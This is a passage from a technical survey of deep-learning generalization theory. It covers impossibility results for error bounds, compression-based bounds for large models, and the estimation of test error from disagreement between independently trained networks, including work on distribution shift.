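Gastpar and colleagues ask whether any bound can be close to the true test error for every algorithm and every distribution. Suppose a class of functions can produce every labelling of d inputs, and the training set contains half of them. An algorithm that outputs the right function has zero error. One that picks a random function among those that fit the training set gets about half of the unseen inputs wrong, or a quarter of all inputs. The training set and the learned function can be the same in both cases, so the best compromise is to estimate an error of one eighth, which is off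 by one eighth in each case. Gastpar and colleagues prove that every estimate based only on the training set and the learned function is off by about this much for a large share of combinations of algorithm and distribution.

Knowing which algorithm produced the function does not fully solve the problem. In rich enough classes, any algorithm that learns some distributions well has others on which no estimator can reliably determine its error from the training set. In one example with 11 labels, the error is always either 0 or about 91%, and no estimator can correctly determine which with a probability above 60%.

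These theorems cover more kinds of bound than Nagarajan and Kolter's, but they apply a stricter standard, that a bound be tight for all distributions. In Nagarajan and Kolter's result, two-sided uniform convergence fails even for a single distribution that the theorist knows perfectly. Neither result implies the other. Gastpar and colleagues recommend that theorists state which distributions or algorithms a bound is meant for, which makes assumptions about the distribution a possible way forward. They also grant that a bound need not be tight everywhere to be useful, since one can calculate its value for a particular network.

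### Compression and language models

Andrew Gordon Wilson takes this practical approach in *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different*. Instead of excluding functions from the class, the theorist gives each function h a weight P(h) before seeing the data, with larger weights for simpler functions. With probability at least 1 − δ,

test error ≤ training error + √( (ln(1/P(h)) + ln(1/δ)) / 2m )

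If the weight reflects how briefly the function can be described, ln(1/P(h)) is roughly 0.69 times the number of bits in the network's compressed file. For a network that compresses to 1,000 bytes and was trained on 50,000 examples, the last term is about 0.24, or 24 percentage points. The CIFAR-10 network of Zhang and colleagues takes about 6.6 million bytes uncompressed, far too many for a useful bound.

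According to Wilson, researchers have obtained non-vacuous bounds of this kind for models with millions and even billions of parameters, including large language models. They had to adapt the method for language models because the usual measure of error has no upper limit and the words in a text are not independent. The guarantee covers the function that the compressed file reproduces, so if compression alters the weights, it applies to the altered network, not the original.

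These bounds are consistent with the theorem. The formula rests on Hoeffding's inequality, which bounds deviations in both directions, so the theorem applies to it too. In the linear example, the last term must be close to 1 for most training sets, so no coding scheme chosen in advance can store the classifier, with the noise it contains, in much less than three bits per training example. A compressed language model with a non-vacuous bound cannot be storing that much noise, so it falls outside the conditions under which the theorem makes bounds vacuous.

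Wilson defends the older frameworks, but by 2026 some commentators had reached nearly the opposite conclusion and treated the 2019 paper as the end of the attempt to explain deep learning with classical bounds. In their view, an explanation must not rely on the worst case over a class of functions, and nobody has yet found one that meets this requirement. The language-model results are evidence against the strongest form of this view, since they are classical bounds that give meaningful guarantees for very large networks. But a bound based on file size relies on the network being compressible, and doesn't explain why training on real data produces networks that compress so well.

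## 2021: estimating test error from unlabelled data, and what counts as an explanation

After proving that uniform convergence could fail, Nagarajan set aside the search for a bound and tried to predict test error directly. *Assessing Generalization via Disagreement* (Jiang, Nagarajan and colleagues, 2021) shows that two training runs and a set of unlabelled inputs can be enough to estimate it. Chapters 10 and 11 of the thesis are based on this paper.

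### Two training runs and no labels

A researcher trains the same architecture twice, until each copy fits its training set perfectly. The two runs differ in their initial weights, the order of the examples, or the sample of training data. The researcher then gives both networks new, unlabelled inputs and uses the rate at which their answers differ as the estimate of test error.

It isn't obvious why the rate at which two networks disagree should match their test error. Suppose each network mislabels 10% of new images. If they make identical mistakes, they never disagree, and if they never err on the same image, they disagree on 20% of images. With two classes, the disagreement rate is 10% only if the networks share exactly half of their mistakes.

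Nakkiran and Bansal (2020), in *Distributional Generalization*, had already found that the two rates nearly match for neural networks, decision trees and kernel methods. In one test, with classifiers trained on random samples of 5,000 CIFAR-10 images, the probability that two classifiers agreed was within 0.8% of their accuracy. But they trained the two classifiers in each pair on separate training sets. This requires extra labelled data, which a practitioner could use to measure the error directly.

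Jiang and colleagues found that the match nearly survives when both networks learn from the same training set, although one would expect such networks to agree almost everywhere. They trained 100 networks of a standard design, ResNet18, in each of four settings, using 10,000 training examples:

| What differs between runs | CIFAR-10: test error | CIFAR-10: disagreement | CIFAR-100: test error | CIFAR-100: disagreement |
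|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data and initialization | 33.6% | 34.8% | 67.9% | 69.5% |
| Data only | 34.1% | 35.4% | 68.2% | 69.8% |
| Initialization only | 33.7% | 30.7% | 68.1% | 59.5% |
| Order of examples only | 33.5% | 30.2% | 67.9% | 58.8% |

The disagreement rate between networks trained on different data slightly overestimates their test error. When the networks share training data, which avoids the need for extra labels, the rate underestimates the error by about three percentage points on CIFAR-10 and nine on CIFAR-100.

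Disagreement also tracked the small changes in test error from varying the width, learning rate, batch size and other settings, with a squared correlation generally above 0.85. Part of that correlation came from the difference between networks trained with and without data augmentation (altered copies of the training images). Within each group, the squared correlation was around 0.7.

### Why the two rates match

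The explanation in Chapter 11 treats all the networks a training procedure might produce as an ensemble whose members vote. If 80% of them label an image a cat, the ensemble's confidence in "cat" is 0.8. The ensemble is calibrated if 80% of the images with this confidence are cats and the same holds at every other confidence level.

In a task with only cats and dogs, a confidence of 0.8 in "cat" means that 80% of the networks vote "cat". On images with that confidence, two networks picked at random disagree with probability 0.8 × 0.2 + 0.2 × 0.8, or 0.32. Under calibration, the true label behaves like the vote of one more network, because 80% of these images are cats and 20% are dogs. 20% of the networks mislabel the cats and 80% mislabel the dogs, so the expected error is the same sum, 0.32. For a confidence of q, both rates equal 2q(1 − q), so they match at every level of confidence and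 therefore overall.

Disagreement and error match over groups of images, rather than on each image. In the example, the expected disagreement is 0.32 on every image, but the expected error is 0.2 on a cat and 0.8 on a dog. Nakkiran and Bansal had considered a simpler account, in which every input is either so easy that all networks classify it correctly or so hard that their predictions are all random guesses. The two rates would then match on each input. They rejected this account because many real inputs fall between these extremes.

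When there are many classes, an ensemble is unlikely to be calibrated for each one. Nagarajan therefore proves the result from a weaker condition that pools the classes. He also shows that the gap between expected disagreement and expected error is at most the calibration error, which measures the total departure from this condition. The two can be equal even without calibration, because departures at different confidence levels can cancel out.

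In the experiments, the calibration error was larger where the gap between disagreement rate and test error was larger, but it was three to ten times the size of that gap. For CIFAR-100 networks that differed only in initialization, the calibration error was 0.38. With a disagreement rate of 59.5%, the theorem then guarantees only that the test error is between about 21% and 98%. The theorem is much better at explaining the pattern than at guaranteeing any particular estimate.

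Nagarajan acknowledges several gaps. The theory does not predict when training will produce a calibrated ensemble. It also concerns averages over many networks and does not explain why a single pair usually gives a rate close to the average. The match was poor for accurate fully connected networks trained on all of MNIST, although it held for the same kind of network trained on only 2,000 digits.

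Results were also mixed when the test images came from a different source. The PACS collection shows the same seven classes in photographs, artworks, cartoons and sketches. For networks pretrained on ImageNet, the match roughly held in nine of the twelve pairings of different training and test styles. It failed when networks were trained on photographs and tested on cartoons or sketches, and when they were trained on sketches and tested on photographs.

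### Checking calibration requires labels

Kirsch and Gal (2022), in *A Note on "Assessing Generalization of SGD via Disagreement"*, object that the reasoning is circular when used as a guarantee. The estimate is trustworthy if the ensemble is calibrated on the new data, but checking calibration requires labels for that data, and with those labels one can calculate the error directly. Jiang and colleagues added this caveat to their paper after reading a draft of the note.

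One could avoid the circularity by assuming that calibration carries over from data where it has been checked. Kirsch and Gal tested this assumption with 25 networks trained on CIFAR-10. As they included images on which the networks disagreed more, calibration got worse, even on ordinary CIFAR-10 test images, and it was worse still on CINIC-10, which adds shrunken ImageNet images. However, the gap between disagreement and test error levelled off, so the estimate held up in conditions where calibration could not explain its success.

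They also shorten the proof to a few lines. The expected disagreement is the error rate the ensemble would have if its own confidences were correct, and calibration means they are correct. This assumption is so close to the conclusion that it leaves most of the result unexplained. *It's an Alignment, Not a Trade-off* (2023) derives the same equality differently. In its derivation, disagreement equals the variance of the networks' predictions, and test error equals half of the total squared error, which is the sum of variance and squared bias. Disagreement and test error are therefore equal exactly when squared bias equals variance.

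Jiang, Baek and Kolter (2023), in *On the Joint Interaction of Models, Data, and Features*, tried to explain the match between agreement and accuracy without assuming calibration. They examined 20 networks and found that a few features appear in many images while most are rare. More of the networks had learned the common features. They built a simplified model in which some inputs contain a few common features and others contain many rare ones. A network labels an input correctly if it has learned at least one of the input's features, and otherwise guesses. In simulations, agreement stayed close to accuracy as long as the ratio of common to rare features stayed fixed.

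The model predicted that merging CIFAR-10 classes into larger ones would not disturb the match, and the gap stayed at 4 or 5 percentage points. It predicted that dividing the images by how blue they are would disturb it, because this changes the mix of features, and the gap then ranged from 5 to 10 points across the five groups. The equality can therefore fail on ordinary photographs even when training and test images come from the same source. However, the model was fitted to observed features and does not derive them from how gradient descent works.

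### Data from a different source

Practitioners usually need the estimate most when new data differ from the training data. *Agreement-on-the-Line* (Baek, Jiang and colleagues, 2022) uses disagreement in this setting without requiring it to equal the error. Earlier work had shown that, across many models, accuracy on shifted data is often a linear function of accuracy on the original data, once both are rescaled. The paper found that when this holds, agreement between pairs of networks follows almost the same line. For satellite images, the slopes were 0.952 for accuracy and 0.954 for agreement.

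To use this pattern, a researcher measures how often pairs of networks agree on the original and shifted data, fits a line, and uses it to convert a network's known accuracy on the original data into a prediction for the shifted data. Where the linear pattern held, the predictions were off by at most about two percentage points on average. Accuracy did not follow a line for images of cancer tissue or wildlife photographs from camera traps, but neither did agreement, so a researcher can detect the problem without labels. The method works for networks of different architectures, which the calibration theorem does not cover, but no comparable theory so far explains the pattern. *Model Agreement via Anchoring* (2026) notes that this line of work gives no conditions under which independently trained models will agree.

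The source of randomness matters more with pretrained models. In the thesis, changing the data order worked about as well as changing the initialization. *Predicting the Performance of Foundation Models via Agreement-on-the-Line* (2024) reports that this does not hold for models that start from the same pretrained weights and are then trained only lightly. Only randomly initializing the final layer reliably produced the pattern. On corrupted CIFAR-10 images, its estimates had an average relative error of about 15%, compared with 37% for changing the data order and 36% for using different subsets of the data. Models that differed only in data order or subset remained too similar, so they agreed too often on the shifted data.

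Recent work on language models gives further reason for caution. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) finds that two related Llama models gave the same wrong answer on 97% of the multiple-choice questions that both got wrong, compared with a third expected by chance, so these questions add almost nothing to the disagreement rate. More accurate models also had more strongly correlated errors. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, measured an average correlation of 0.21 between the errors of ten language models used as judges, and recommend checking for shared mistakes on a small set of trusted examples. Jiang and colleagues compared repeated runs of one training procedure, which neither study tests. The estimate also needs some shared errors to work, as the two-class example shows, but measuring how much the models share errors again requires some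 labels.

### The Optimist and the Pessimist

The estimator uses information the learner never had, so it breaks the thesis's rule for explanations. In Chapter 13, Nagarajan reconsiders the rule through a dialogue between an Optimist, who wants bounds that use unlabelled data, and a Pessimist, who doubts that such bounds can explain anything.

The Pessimist accepts disagreement as a way to predict test error. But a bound that uses fresh data may effectively be a hold-out test rather than an explanation, and unlabelled data are only somewhat less suspect than labelled data. The CIFAR-100 results support this doubt, because disagreement closely matched test error even for networks that got over two thirds of the images wrong. Calibration helps explain why the estimate is accurate, but not why the error is high or low.

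The Optimist replies that theorists already accept explanations that use extra information. In the direct approach, they often assume that the inputs are Gaussian with a particular covariance matrix, which describes how the input features vary together. The resulting formula for test error may depend on properties of this matrix that the learner never had access to. The Pessimist suspects that such a proof merely calculates the hold-out error with algebra instead of a computer. But the Optimist points out that the formula can also show which properties make a distribution easy to learn. Those properties can cause good generalization whether or not the learner has access to them.

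The Pessimist then gives a counterexample in which the data form a few tight clusters, each containing a single class. Saying that the network generalizes because the distribution is well organized doesn't explain how it recovered the clusters from a finite sample. Flat minima raise the same problem. Trained networks resist noise on both training and test data, but a theorist who assumes the resistance on test data skips the step that Nagarajan's earlier noise-resilience bound tried to prove.

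The Optimist concedes the point for any property that the learner inferred from its training data, but other properties may be impossible to infer. In linear regression with more dimensions than examples, the training inputs give no information about directions they do not span, unless one makes assumptions about the distribution. A theorist who insists on deducing what happens in those directions from the training set will end up with a vacuous bound. The theorist can only state that the distribution happened to be favorable.

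They settle on a distinction between deliberate and fortuitous causes of generalization. Deliberate causes include the biases of the training algorithm and any structure that the learner found in its data and used, and an explanation has to derive their effects. Fortuitous causes are helpful properties of the data distribution that the learner did not infer, and an explanation may assume them if it says so. The distinction matters in practice because researchers can improve how a learner exploits structure but cannot change the properties of the task.

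This answers the objection to the original rule, but it makes explanations harder to judge. A theorist could call any inconvenient step fortuitous and assume it. When the Pessimist asks how to sort a list of ImageNet's properties into the two kinds, the Optimist leaves the question to future work.

### The proposed programme and later attempts

The dialogue also outlines a new kind of bound, based on the conjecture that a trained network consists of a simple part and a noisy part. Theorists would apply uniform convergence only to the simple part, using a measure of complexity that depends on the distribution. Unlabelled data or assumptions about the structure of the data would then show that the noisy part rarely changes the answer. The two steps combine as follows:

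test error of the network ≤ test error of the simple part + disagreement rate between the two

This holds because the network can be wrong only where the simple part is also wrong or where their answers differ. Estimating the second term requires no labels. If both classifiers are fixed in advance and disagree on 3% of 10,000 fresh images, Hoeffding's inequality limits their true disagreement rate to about 4.5%, with 99% confidence. The explanation for the noisy part would be that the network was lucky, because many of its weights happen not to matter on this distribution, although nothing in the training data showed this.

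Nagarajan moved to Google Research and later worked on the limits of training language models to predict the next token, while other researchers developed bounds close to this proposal. Bazinet, Zantedeschi and Germain (2026) use nearly the same inequality in *Bound to Disagree*. They replace the simple part with a surrogate, a separate classifier that has a good bound of its own, and measure its disagreement with the full network on unlabelled data. For a CIFAR-10 network with a test error of 5.84%, their bound is 28.1% with a PAC-Bayes surrogate and 35.1% with a compressed one. A bound based on the norms of the same network's weights was about 4 × 10²¹%.

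These bounds are informative and apply to the original, unmodified network, but they explain less than Nagarajan hoped for. A separate surrogate does not show that the network's own weights split into two parts. The compressed surrogate also did most of its learning before the bound applied. Bazinet and colleagues pretrained it on half of the training images, then used other images to train an adjustment of about 30 bytes and calculate the bound. The adjustment improved the surrogate only slightly, if at all, so those other images served almost as a labelled hold-out set, much as the Pessimist feared. Their tightest bound, 17.4%, openly uses a hold-out test for the surrogate. These limits do not weaken the bounds as certificates, the purpose Bazinet and colleagues give them.

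Rosenfeld and Garg (2023), in *(Almost) Provable Error Bounds Under Distribution Shift via Disagreement Discrepancy*, rely more openly on a favorable distribution. They search for a second classifier, the critic, that agrees with the network on the original data but disagrees with it as much as possible on the shifted data. They then assume that the network's error rises between the two datasets by no more than its disagreement with the critic does. The assumption is plausible because the true labels are not chosen to make a particular network fail, but unlabelled data cannot confirm it.

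The bound also depends on finding a critic that disagrees enough with the network. *On the Bayes Inconsistency of Disagreement Discrepancy Surrogates* (2025) shows that the loss function used in this search can fail to find one, and proposes another. On CIFAR-10.1, a newer set of similar images, the 2023 method gave a valid bound of 19.4% for a network with an error of 9.3%. With images deliberately perturbed at a rate of 50%, the error rose to 35.7%, but the bound rose only to 20.2%. The new loss raised the bound to 28.5%, which was still too low. On images with simulated frost and the same rate of perturbation, the error was again 35.7%. The new loss gave a valid bound of 51.9%, while the older method's bound of 27.0% was too low.
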